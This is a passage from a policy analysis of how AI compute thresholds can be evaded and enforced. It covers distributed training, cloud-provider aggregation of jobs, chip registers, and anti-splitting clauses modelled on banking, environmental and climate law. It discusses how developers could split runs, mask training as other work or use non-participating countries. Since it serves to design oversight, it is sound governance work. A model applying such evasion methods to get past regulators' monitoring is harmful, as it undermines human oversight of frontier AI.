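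The EU's consortium rule can cover a project like Tapestry. The American state laws count the compute a person has used or intends to use. A company that rents chips uses them without owning them, so a court could reasonably find that a coordinator uses the chips it directs. That reasoning fails for the five equal firms described at the start, because if they decide everything jointly, none has clearly used more than 10^26 operations. A drafter could fix this by counting the whole run toward every member with a vote on how training proceeds or whether to release the model, and letting one member file the paperwork for all.

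Liability for harm is harder to divide. If every participant were liable for the full damage, a student who lent a graphics card for a weekend could be ruined by a model that somebody else designed. If participants paid in proportion to their compute, a victim of a model like Pluralis-8B might have to pursue 330 people, most of them for trivial sums. It seems fairer to make the members who make the decisions jointly liable for all the damage, and to exempt compute suppliers unless they knew that the project was dangerous. But those members may have little money, so a large project might also need insurance.

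The people running a network can also change. BlockEden.xyz reports that the team behind Covenant-72B left its network within weeks of announcing the model, and that others then took up the trillion-parameter plan. A rule that placed duties on whoever runs the network would make the newcomers responsible for a model they had not trained. It would be better to place the duties on the team that trained and released the model.

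### Adding up jobs at cloud providers

Most developers outside the largest companies rent their chips, so cloud providers have records of their chip use. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose using these records to find large training runs that a customer has divided into smaller jobs. They describe a design and explain how it would handle each type of splitting, but do not test it on real cloud records.

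In one design, cloud providers verify their customers' identities ("know your customer"). Providers already collect names, billing details and internet addresses. For each job, they also record the total operations, the speed and the rate at which machines exchange data, without looking at the customer's code or data. A job counts as training if the customer declares it as training or if all three figures are high, and as possible training if only one or two are.

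Providers report large jobs to a central body, which adds up each customer's jobs over time. It also adds together jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data, since these may be parts of one training run. If the total reaches the legal threshold, or the customer is computing fast enough to reach it within a few years, an inspector investigates.

Providers have to report jobs well below the legal threshold, or the central body would never hear about the pieces of a split training run. For a threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest reporting possible training jobs from 10^24. At the rental price used earlier, a job of that size costs about $1.4 million.

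Suppose a company trains one model in five successive jobs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, using three cloud providers.

| Job | Provider | Provider's own total | Customer's total at the central body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | B | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | C | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 4 | A | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 5 | B | 6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

No provider exceeds 6 × 10^25, so none would have reason to report if reporting began at 10^26. If it began at 10^24, providers would report all five jobs, and the central body would see the total pass 10^26 with the fourth. Seferis and Fist also include jobs that a customer has booked but not started, so an inspector could ask questions before the total crosses the threshold.

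The same records can be used to check what developers declare. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests comparing two estimates of training compute, one based on the model's parameters and training tokens and the other on hardware time. If a developer declares 100 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens, training should have taken about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.8 million H100-hours on the Commission's assumptions. If the provider billed for 6 million, the developer would have to explain the rest, perhaps as failed experiments or work on another model.

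### What the design assumes

The design assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the largest runs, that they share reports, and that their customers want to finish a model within about 18 months. The second assumption is the most doubtful. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers share reports only partially today, and that the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. Otherwise, a customer could place some jobs with a provider in a country that does not take part, and the central total would be too low.

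The sum also depends on knowing which accounts belong together. If a parent company's subsidiaries appear as separate customers, their jobs are not added together. Providers would therefore need to record who controls each customer, which raises the same difficulties as the common-control test. Even with perfect records of control, the five independent firms' training would not be added together, because each firm really is a different customer.

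The evidence on distributed training has changed the most since Seferis and Fist did their analysis. They cited experiments from 2023 and 2024 that trained models of up to a billion parameters across four servers, and considered it unclear whether such methods would scale. They also expected linked jobs to exchange so much data, at such regular intervals, that a provider would notice, but conceded that their method fails if sites can train almost independently. Covenant-72B is about 70 times larger than the largest of those models, and its participants sent less than 1% of a full update once every 30 steps. They still had to exchange data, but so little that traffic is a weaker clue that jobs are linked. The whole run also used less than half of the 10^24 operations that would trigger a report.

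### False alarms and lost privacy

A customer's total can pass the threshold even if the customer trains no large model. A company that trains 20 separate models in a year, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, reaches 10^26 FLOP. To clear the company, an inspector would have to find out whether any job continued from the parameters of an earlier one. The design also flags customers for using compute quickly. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in three years would take about 2,100 H100 chips running continuously, which would cost some $47 million a year to rent. A drug company or a chatbot operator could use that many chips without training a language model.

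Seferis and Fist accept such mistakes because they would rather inspect a harmless customer than miss a dangerous run, and because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. This is reasonable for a threshold of 10^26. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, the same method would flag customers for speed at about 210 chips, and jobs costing $140,000 or more would be reported. The reports would then cover many universities and start-ups, so mistakes would no longer affect only a few companies.

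Customers would also lose some privacy, even if nobody looks at their code. A record of a company's large jobs would show when it is training a model, how big the model may be and which providers it uses, and competitors would pay for that information. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing legal names with identifiers. But the central body can only add up a customer's jobs if its identifier is the same at every provider, so anyone who linked the identifier to one known job could trace that customer's other jobs. A regulator would need strict limits on who can see the records, and should delete reports once they are too old to affect a total.

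### Chips that nobody rents

Companies that own their chips and volunteers with graphics cards at home are not cloud customers. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated how developers could avoid laws that rely on finding large computing clusters. In the simulation, developers could spread hardware over sites below every proposed registration limit and still exceed the existing compute thresholds, although at greater cost. The simulation extrapolates well beyond any published run, and its figures are least certain above 10^26 operations. Rahman thinks the extra cost makes this unattractive for now, but that developers might pay it if regulation became a serious obstacle.

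Rahman recommends, among other responses, a chip register in which owners report when they acquire, transfer or scrap AI chips. Distributed training is less efficient, so it needs more chips in total, and these would be harder to gather unnoticed if the register covered most of the world's chips. Future chips could also help confirm their location. A server would send a chip a coded question and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometers away.

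The main limit is that most chips already in use cannot verify their location and cannot easily gain the ability. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A register that missed 1% of them would miss the equivalent of 157,000 H100s, six times the number needed to perform 10^26 operations in three months. The register would have to be nearly complete to rule out a hidden training run, although an incomplete one would still make such a run riskier to attempt.

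Rahman also recommends paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them against retaliation. In 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would do something similar for violations of chip export rules. A program for unreported training runs would work with existing chips. It suits distributed training because a run split across more sites needs more staff, any of whom could report it. But it would have little effect on a run backed by a foreign government, whose employees are hard to reach and may have good reason to stay silent.

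Rahman's other main response is short-notice inspections, which the United States and Russia have used at each other's nuclear sites. Evidence from one site may lead inspectors to the rest, but a distributed run can continue after losing a site, so inspectors would need to visit several at once. They would also need a reason to suspect a site, which will usually come from a register, a financial investigation or an informant.

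### Whether compute thresholds will fail

Soon after the veto of SB 1047, Dean Ball, who later coauthored the proposal for company-wide rules, doubted that these measures would be enough. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that a customer-identification rule with a compute threshold shows people exactly how small each piece of a training run must be to avoid it. Large companies want to train across sites because power is scarce, universities and start-ups want to pool their chips, and Chinese developers want to get around export controls. Ball expected progress because so many people were working on decentralized training, and suspected that lasting regulation would need something other than compute thresholds.

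Ball wrote that nobody knew whether a training run could span facilities with different owners or mix different types of chip. The Covenant-72B run has since spanned facilities with different owners, and the Pluralis-8B run used a mix of mostly consumer graphics cards. Ball also thought training was unlikely ever to spread over millions of personal devices, and no run has come close.

Ball's point about customer identification is strongest when the duty to identify customers starts at the same compute threshold as the duty to regulate the model, as it did in SB 1047. If a run of 10^26 FLOP were split among four facilities, none of them would have to identify the customer. Under Seferis and Fist's proposal, each quarter would be 25 times the size that triggers a report. The lower threshold answers Ball's point well when one customer rents from cooperating providers, but not when many owners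 pool their own chips. In that case, a regulator would depend on registers and informants.

The replies work better for larger training runs. Few groups can assemble the 26,000 or more H100 chips needed for a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP, and they would find it hard to do so without suppliers, staff or banks noticing. A few dozen participants have completed a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP over the internet, and no affordable monitoring system would find every project of that size. Because training methods keep improving, Ball's conclusion will become more persuasive if thresholds stay the same and nothing else covers the models below them.

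Ball also warns that heavy-handed control could push AI development out of sight, as prohibition did with drugs. Open projects have the most to lose from this. They recruit in public and publish their methods, and Covenant's system scores each participant's work to pay rewards. A regulator could ask the coordinator of such a run for a short notice stating the planned compute and naming a responsible person. Requiring the coordinator to identify every volunteer would be far more burdensome and might discourage the next project from announcing itself.

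## Writing a rule against deliberate splitting

Cloud records can show a regulator that several training jobs belong together, but the regulator can act on this only if the law counts them as one. Lawmakers have tried three kinds of rule against splitting in other fields, and each has failed in a different way. An intent rule punishes anyone who splits an activity to stay below a threshold. A relatedness rule treats activities as one when facts such as common management connect them, whatever anyone intended. An automatic rule adds up all activity within a fixed period or distance.

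### Cash deposits and proof of intent

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they add up each customer's transactions on the same day. A shopkeeper who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon triggers a report. If the shopkeeper deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday, neither deposit triggers a report. Congress covered this second case in 1986 by adding an intent rule to the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, which makes it a crime to split transactions "for the purpose of evading" the report, or to help someone else do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender was also breaking another law.

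In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required proof that the customer knew structuring was illegal. Congress then removed that requirement by deleting the word "willfully" from the offense. According to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters (TIGTA), the government must still show that the customer split the transactions, knew that banks report amounts above $10,000, and meant to avoid the report. It does not have to show that the money came from crime.

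From fiscal 2012 to 2015, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used the law to seize assets worth $193.1 million in 736 investigations based mainly on structuring. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that most seizures took legally earned money from businesses. In 231 such cases the government kept $17.1 million, or about $74,000 per case. Agents relied mainly on the pattern of deposits, and usually interviewed the owner only after taking the money. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic explanation for the deposits, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered it. A restaurant might, for example, bank its takings every evening because its insurance covers only $10,000 in cash.

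In October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in unusual circumstances. Investigations leading to civil seizures, which need no criminal conviction, fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. By July 2026, Syracuse University's Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse listed only four convictions under the structuring law for the fiscal year that began in October 2025.

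The agents could not observe intent, so they inferred it from deposits just below $10,000, which honest businesses also make. A regulator who saw two training runs of 9 × 10^25 FLOP each would be tempted to infer intent from size alone. AI companies leave more evidence than shopkeepers, because a large run requires budgets, chip bookings and engineering plans, but a company with good lawyers will be careful about what it writes in those plans.

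### Air rules on concealment and fragmentation

EPA has banned evasion of its air standards since the 1970s, and its wording came to include splitting. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Circumvention* (1974), which applies to standards for new plants, forbids equipment or processes that conceal a violation. For example, a plant with too much dust in its exhaust may not blow in clean air to lower the concentration without removing any dust. That rule does not mention splitting, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Circumvention* (1975), on hazardous pollutants, also forbids "the piecemeal carrying out of an operation" to avoid a standard that applies only above a certain size.

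An AI law needs to cover concealment as well as splitting. Seferis and Fist describe "masking", in which a developer disguises training as another kind of work, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that the training looks like serving customers. A ban on splitting would not cover a masked run that the developer never divided.

A later regulation for toxic pollutants, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited activities and circumvention* (1994), combines an objective rule with an intent rule. Under the objective rule, dividing the ownership of an operation within one facility does not change which standards apply if there is "no real change in control". If a chemical company sells a reactor to a subsidiary but continues to run it, the same standards apply, and EPA does not have to ask why the company made the sale. The intent rule, in the same paragraph, forbids owners to rebuild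 a plant in phases in order to avoid the stricter requirements for new sources. Intent matters here because a company may also rebuild in phases to keep production going.

It is hard to tell how often EPA has used these provisions. Its index of guidance on splitting, which may be incomplete, lists only the seven documents mentioned earlier, and they concern permits for enlarged plants. The "real change in control" test has the same weakness as EPA's 2018 letter on the landfill, because companies write their own contracts.

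### Peat bogs and a ring road

In the EU, the law on splitting grew out of court cases about environmental impact assessments, which must be done before authorities approve a project likely to have significant environmental effects. Ireland required an assessment for peat extraction only above 50 hectares, and for new forests only above 70 hectares over three years, so several developers could each plant 69 hectares side by side without one. The country had at least 49 peat producers, and no peat project had ever had an assessment.

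The European Commission took Ireland to court, and Ireland replied that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. In 1999 the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* rejected that defense. The wording of the Irish law was itself at fault, and because assessments are meant to prevent damage, the Commission did not have to wait for damage to occur. The judges held that a country may exempt a whole class of small projects only if their combined effects are unlikely to be significant. Ireland had also ignored the nature and location of projects, although a small project can do great harm in a sensitive place.

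This reasoning binds governments that set thresholds. It goes further than any ban on evasion because it also covers unrelated developers who never meant to evade a threshold. If the same principle applied to AI, a legislature would have to show that all the models below 10^26 FLOP are harmless in combination, and nobody has the data to show that.

Peat cutting continued after the European Commission won the case. Ireland lowered its thresholds in 2001, according to a summary by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. But in June 2026, almost 27 years after the judgment, the Commission announced that it was taking Ireland to court again. Its *Commission decides to refer Ireland to the Court of Justice* acknowledges that Irish authorities have acted since 2020 against private commercial sites above 50 hectares, but says that significant cutting continues without permission, especially on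 smaller sites, and that nobody is enforcing the law locally. The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to court* (2026) reports that companies without the required permits export 370,000 tonnes of peat a year, worth about €40 million. In practice, the old 50-hectare threshold still largely determines who faces enforcement.

In a Spanish case, a single authority, the city of Madrid, divided the rebuilding of almost its entire ring road, the M-30, into 15 projects. Regional rules required an assessment for work on more than five kilometers of road, and only one of the 15 exceeded that. By some estimates, the whole scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25%. The city said it had never intended to avoid the rules. In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the same European court, the CJEU, did not need to decide whether that was true. It told the Spanish court to check whether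 the projects belonged together because of their geographical proximity, similarities and interactions.

These criteria are sensible but vague, because the judges did not explain how similar or how close projects have to be. The ruling also came too late, three and a half years after Madrid approved the projects in January 2005. The road was almost complete by the time of the ruling, according to Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*.

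A national border can also split a project without anyone planning it. In a later case from Austria, the CJEU required an assessment of a power line whose total length exceeded the 15-kilometer threshold, although the section inside Austria was shorter. A training run spread over data centers in several countries raises the same question of whether to count the whole project or only the part inside one country.

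### Automatic tests for small climate projects

The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism let projects that reduced greenhouse gas emissions in developing countries earn credits. Small projects could use a simpler procedure, so developers had a reason to split large ones, a practice the mechanism's officials called debundling.

The Clean Development Mechanism's *Assessment of debundling for small-scale project activities* sets a test that leaves almost no room for judgment. A small project counts as part of a larger one if another small project has the same participants, uses the same type of technology, was registered within the previous two years, and lies within one kilometer. Suppose a company registers a 14-megawatt wind farm and a year later applies to register another 600 meters away. Their combined capacity exceeds the 15-megawatt limit for small renewable energy projects,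 so the second wind farm must follow the full procedure. If each had a capacity of 7 megawatts, the total would be below the limit and both could use the simpler procedure.

Nobody has to prove intent, and an outside auditor checks the project before it joins the register, so a developer cannot finish the work while a court considers the question. But a company can see exactly how to pass the test, for example by building the second wind farm 1.1 kilometers away, waiting 25 months, or registering it under another company.

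The test could also catch honest projects. A program that installed small biogas units in thousands of homes would have put many of them within a kilometer of each other. In 2009 and 2010 the mechanism's board therefore exempted units no larger than 1% of the limit. It also dropped the distance condition for transport projects, because vehicles move.

Fixed numbers did not settle every dispute about what the rule meant. UNFCCC's *Debundling check of a SSC project activity*, a set of slides, describes a case in which officials had to ask whether a project to avoid methane from rotting plant waste belonged to the same category as projects that produced energy. The test went through five versions between 2007 and 2023. Its revision history does not include how many projects failed it, so it is unclear how well it prevented deliberate splitting.

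### Anti-splitting clauses in AI laws and bills

None of the AI laws in force or due to start in January appears to ban splitting itself. The EU comes closest, because its guidelines add up one provider's training over a model's life and treat a joint project as having one provider. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 count a developer's later training of its own model. But they do not add up affiliates' compute, so they do not cover the two subsidiaries described earlier, which use 6 × 10^25 FLOP each.

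Congress has paid more attention to money than to compute. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the later FRONTIER Act, objects that such a test would let a laboratory with many investors but no revenue train frontier models without any duties. The FRONTIER Act removes the revenue requirement for its basic duties.

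The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also makes its spending test hard to avoid. For the heavier duties, it adds up the revenue and AI spending of a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, and counts spending however accountants record it. A company that spends $600 million one year and $500 million the next therefore meets the bill's $1 billion spending threshold.

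The bill does not treat compute this way. Its definition of a frontier model counts the developer's later fine-tuning but not an affiliate's training, so the two subsidiaries would not be covered. Its definition of an affiliate refers to control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, although a court would probably include one. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the regulator could raise the compute threshold. The bill gives it no power to lower the threshold, which it might want to do if developers kept their training just below 10^26.

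Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, appeared in the same period. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. It is less clear how they would treat a run that a developer had split. This matters most for the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval is a much greater burden than notification, so developers would have a stronger reason to split their runs.

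### Three clauses and four cases

The clauses below are drafts for a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The two-year period in the automatic clause comes from the Clean Development Mechanism. The relatedness clause uses shared weights or a shared product instead of physical proximity.

| Type | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Intent | No one may divide the training of a model in order to keep any part of it below the threshold. |
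| Relatedness | Training counts as one run if one person can direct all of it and it contributes to the same weights or the same product. |
| Automatic | All training of general-purpose models by a company and its affiliates within any 24 months counts as one run. |

Suppose a large company plans a run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Moving the whole run to a subsidiary would gain it nothing under the state laws, because the run would still be above the threshold and the parent's revenue would still count. Suppose the company instead does half the training itself and the subsidiary continues from the saved weights, so that each uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The relatedness clause covers both halves because the parent directs them and they produce one set of weights. The automatic clause covers them if both take place within 24 months. Under the intent clause, a regulator would have to prove why the company used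 the subsidiary, and the company may also have had a tax reason.

Another company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, tests it for four months, and adds 5 × 10^25 because the results are promising. The company did not mean to avoid the threshold, so the intent clause does not apply. But the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and there is no good reason to treat it differently from a model trained with the same compute without a pause. The other two clauses cover it, and so do the state laws.

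In the third case, two companies that have never heard of each other download the same open-weight model, which took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Each adds 1.5 × 10^25 to its own copy, for a total of 9.5 × 10^25, and no clause applies. That seems right, because neither model reaches the threshold and nobody directs both companies. An automatic clause that added up all training on the same base model would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and cover both. If the second company had started from the first company's version, its model would have used 1.1 × 10^26, but none of the three clauses would cover it. That would require the running total described earlier.

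The last company stops a run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid the duties. The intent clause as drafted does not apply because the company has not divided anything. A clause that banned any action "to avoid the threshold" would make it an offense to train a smaller model. The relatedness clause doesn't apply either, since there is no other run to add. But the automatic clause would apply if the company also trained a separate model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because the total would be 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP. Almost any company that can afford the large run will train something else within two years.

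| Case | Intent clause | Relatedness clause | Automatic clause | Sensible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the run moved to a subsidiary | Covered if the regulator can prove the purpose | Covered | Covered within 24 months | Covered |
| Training in stages for technical reasons | Not covered | Covered | Covered within 24 months | Covered |
| Two unrelated fine-tuners | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
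| Stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the company trains even one more small model | Not covered |

### Using the clauses together

The relatedness clause gives the sensible result in all four cases, but only because the examples specify who directs each run and which weights it started from. A real regulator would have to find this out. EPA spent years on that kind of question over Summit Petroleum's wells, and it faces similar questions when it applies its "substantially related" test to plant projects.

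The automatic clause would work better as a trigger for paperwork than as the final rule. A company whose 24-month total passed 10^26 FLOP would file a list of its runs, stating which ones continued from earlier weights and which models it planned to offer as one product. It could leave out runs below 1% of the threshold (10^24 FLOP), like the exemption for biogas units. The regulator would then apply the relatedness clause to the list. A company with 30 unrelated models of 5 × 10^24 FLOP each would only have to file the list.

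A company could avoid filing by waiting 24 months between the two halves of a run. Seferis and Fist estimate that a typical run takes about 100 days, and would consider a rule effective if it forced evaders to take three years or more. By that standard, 24 months is too short. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a company that waited two years could train an equally capable model from scratch with about a ninth of the compute. Splitting the original run would then be a poor way to avoid the law, so extending the 24-month period would add little.

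The intent rule could then apply mainly to false entries, missing runs and masked training. A false entry is easier to prove than the reason for setting up a subsidiary. Some omissions will be innocent, though, so the regulator should interview the company and consider its explanation before imposing a penalty. The IRS cases show the harm that can result when officials punish before investigating. If the regulator decides that honestly reported runs belong together, the company should have a few months to meet the ordinary duties and should not be fined.

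To avoid a delay like Madrid's, companies could also ask for a decision before they start training. If the regulator did not answer within, say, 30 days, the runs would count separately. A company could then reserve its chips knowing which rules applied. But an understaffed regulator might miss the deadline and let split runs through, as Irish authorities did with small peat sites even after the law had changed.

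## Regulating developers who are small and independent

A clause against splitting should not treat two independent companies as one developer just because they fine-tune the same open-weight model. But if thousands of companies do this and the harm from their models adds up, the regulator still has a problem. Environmental regulators have tried four approaches to small, independent sources: standard terms that many sites accept, a limit on total pollution divided among the sources, light duties for small sources, and duties on their suppliers. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has taken a different approach to AI by banning one harmful use regardless of the developer's size.

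### Standard terms for building sites

Rain washes soil, oil and concrete residue off building sites into streams. There are too many sites for an agency to write a permit for each, so it writes one general permit with standard terms. A builder reads the permit, writes a plan to prevent pollution and files a notice of intent, according to the flow chart *Do I need to get covered under an NPDES Construction General Permit* (2020). *NPDES Construction General Permit* (2024) sets terms that builders can follow without calculating how much soil a particular site will release. For example, they must install erosion controls and stabilize bare soil immediately if work will stop for more than 14 days.

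In 1999 EPA extended the permits to sites of one to five acres. A smaller site also needs coverage if it belongs to a larger "common plan of development or sale" that will disturb at least an acre. NAHB's *EPA Proposes 2022 Construction General Permit* (2021), from the American home builders' association, gives the example of a builder building one house in a subdivision. If a land company divides ten acres into 40 lots and sells them to 40 builders, all of them need coverage, although none disturbs an acre and nobody controls them all. The shared plan is the basis for treating the sites together, as common control is in air law, and it is much easier to prove. Regulators can also require a permit for an isolated site under an acre if its runoff could break a water quality standard, according to EPA's *Stormwater Phase II Final Rule* (2023).

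General permits have let regulators cover very large numbers of sites, but there is less evidence that they have made streams cleaner. The National Research Council reviewed the whole stormwater program in a 2009 report and doubted that it would adequately control the damage from runoff. One of its criticisms was the lack of rigorous monitoring.

An AI version would apply to people who publish fine-tuned models that reach some level of use. They would file a short notice naming the base model, give an address for reports of misuse, and run a standard test of whether the original safeguards still work. If each notice took $100 worth of time and the regulator reviewed one in 20 at $1,000 each, the total for 10,000 developers would be $1.5 million a year, compared with the $60 million calculated earlier.

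The comparison with construction sites is imperfect. Builders can rely on a silt fence to hold back mud, but AI developers have no safeguard as dependable. An unregistered model may also be visible to no one, whereas an unregistered building site can be seen from the road. The common-plan rule would carry over to only a few cases, such as a bank that hires five firms to fine-tune parts of one product. It would not cover the many thousands of models that unrelated developers have built on Qwen, because nobody planned them.

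### Dividing up a total limit

When a river or lake is too polluted, the Clean Water Act requires the state to calculate how much of the pollutant it can receive and still meet water quality standards. This amount is the total maximum daily load, and the state divides it as follows:

total limit = shares of sources with permits + shares of diffuse sources + safety margin

Suppose a lake can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day, but a sewage plant sends it 60 and the surrounding farms send 140. The state reserves 10 as a safety margin and allots 20 to the plant and 70 to the farms. It writes the plant's limit into its permit, so the plant has to install better treatment. But apart from large livestock operations, farms need no federal permit for their runoff, and many states rely on advice and subsidies to reduce it. If the farms voluntarily cut their phosphorus by 20%, they still send 112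 kilograms, and the lake would be over its limit even if the sewage plant closed.

For a 2013 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, asked state officials about pollution limits that had been in place for years. They reported that 83% of the limits had met their targets for sources with permits, but only 20% had met them for diffuse sources such as farms. These figures are officials' judgments rather than measurements, but the gap is wide. Both groups had numerical targets, but only the sources with permits were legally required to meet them.

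A cap on the total risk from AI would face the same difficulty and also need a unit. One kilogram of phosphorus is much like another, but a stolen identity, a fake nude image and an attack on a power grid have no common measure. Dollars would work for fraud, because losses can be added together. But a regulator dividing a limit of $1 billion a year on voice-cloning fraud among developers would have to know which models the fraudsters used, and victims seldom know. Dividing the limit by downloads would put most of the burden on popular audiobook software.

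A limit on the risk of rare disasters is even harder to divide among developers. If the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10,000 small developers were limited to 1%, each developer's equal share would be about one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that its risk was that low, a developer would need about 3 million independent trials without a failure.

Total harm could still trigger stricter rules, without regulators assigning each developer a share of it. For example, banks could report their losses from voice-cloning fraud, and if the sum stayed above a target for two years, the law could automatically tighten the duties on voice models or on the websites that host them.

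### Light duties for every small source

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA can base its standards for minor sources on controls that are generally available, rather than on the best-controlled plants in the industry. It has done this for small auto body shops. Since 2011, shops that spray paint containing metals such as chromium or lead have had to train their painters, spray inside a filtered booth and use spray guns that waste less paint. They notify EPA once, and again if their details change. Nobody measures the fumes, so the benefit depends on painters using the equipment properly. Still, these light requirements avoid the choice EPA faced with greenhouse gases, which was to require permits for millions of buildings or exempt most of them.

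The EU already has some duties of this kind for AI. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are not human, and people who publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) have had to label them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Small developers have to comply too. A label helps viewers who might otherwise believe a fake video of a politician, but it does little for a person shown in a fake nude image. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reports that such images often already carry a watermark or caption saying they are fake.

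Duties that apply to everyone are also politically vulnerable. The EU's AI Act originally required every company that supplies or professionally uses AI to ensure that its staff understood AI well enough. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty, so that companies must take measures to support staff knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. According to the preamble, the original duty burdened smaller companies in particular.

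A more useful minimum might be a duty to respond, which would require developers to fix or withdraw a model within a set time once somebody showed that it was causing harm. A developer who received no valid complaints would have nothing to do. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of deepfakes of European politicians, reports that the United States and Britain already require platforms to remove AI-made intimate images within 48 hours. However, a duty to respond would begin only after someone had suffered harm and noticed it, and it would have no effect on copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

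### Duties on suppliers

American law requires engine makers to meet emission standards before selling their engines and regulates the fuel that refiners produce, but it does not require drivers to measure their exhaust. A few dozen companies therefore carry the main duties for more than 250 million vehicles. The removal of lead from gasoline shows how well this can work. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%, though part of that fall came from food companies ending their use of lead solder in cans.

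The approach depends on the controls staying in place. EPA estimated in 2020 that over about ten years, owners and mechanics had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks, about 15% of those that had them. It estimated that this added as much pollution as putting 9 million more trucks with intact controls on the roads. The agency mainly responded by pursuing the companies that made and sold the tampering equipment, since there were far fewer of them than truck owners.

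AI also has few suppliers. People who make image models, like those who adapt language models, mostly start from a few companies' products. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a community on the forum 4chan that makes fake nude images and found 4,216 working links to models. About two thirds of the fine-tuned add-ons that its members shared used base models from two companies. SDXL, a version of Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, accounted for 35.9% of the add-ons, and Flux, from Black Forest Labs, for 29.5%.

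Anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further. Its developer's duties must therefore apply mainly before release, when the developer can still filter the training data, test how easily users could undo the safeguards, or decide not to publish the model. After release, other suppliers are in a better position to act.

| Supplier | What it can do | How people can get around it |
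|---|---|---|
| Maker of the base model | Filter training data and test safeguards before release | Train the safeguards away |
| Model host | Reject or remove fine-tuned models | Use another host or a private group |
| App store | Reject or remove apps | Hide the feature until after review, or sell through a website |
| Cloud provider | Identify customers and refuse service | Train on a home computer |
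| Search engine or payment company | Hide the seller or refuse its payments | Share direct links or accept cryptocurrency |

Hosting sites seem to be a particularly promising place to regulate image models from small developers. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most were on one site, Civitai, although they broke its terms of service. The researchers found them through the site's own "Celebrity" tag, so Civitai could have found them the same way. Of 2,000 models analyzed more closely, 96% targeted women. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, under pressure from payment companies. *From Celebrities to Anyone* recommends that hosts block harmful models before publication, since deleting them later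 does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Cloud providers could do very little about these models, and the same is true of any rule based on compute. Hawkins and colleagues report that making one takes as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A card that runs at 80 trillion operations a second performs about 7 × 10^16 FLOP in that time, less than a millionth of the EU's lower threshold.

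Search engines make such tools easier to find. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit in which searches for "nudify", "undress app" and "deepnude" on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to such a tool within the first 20 results.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

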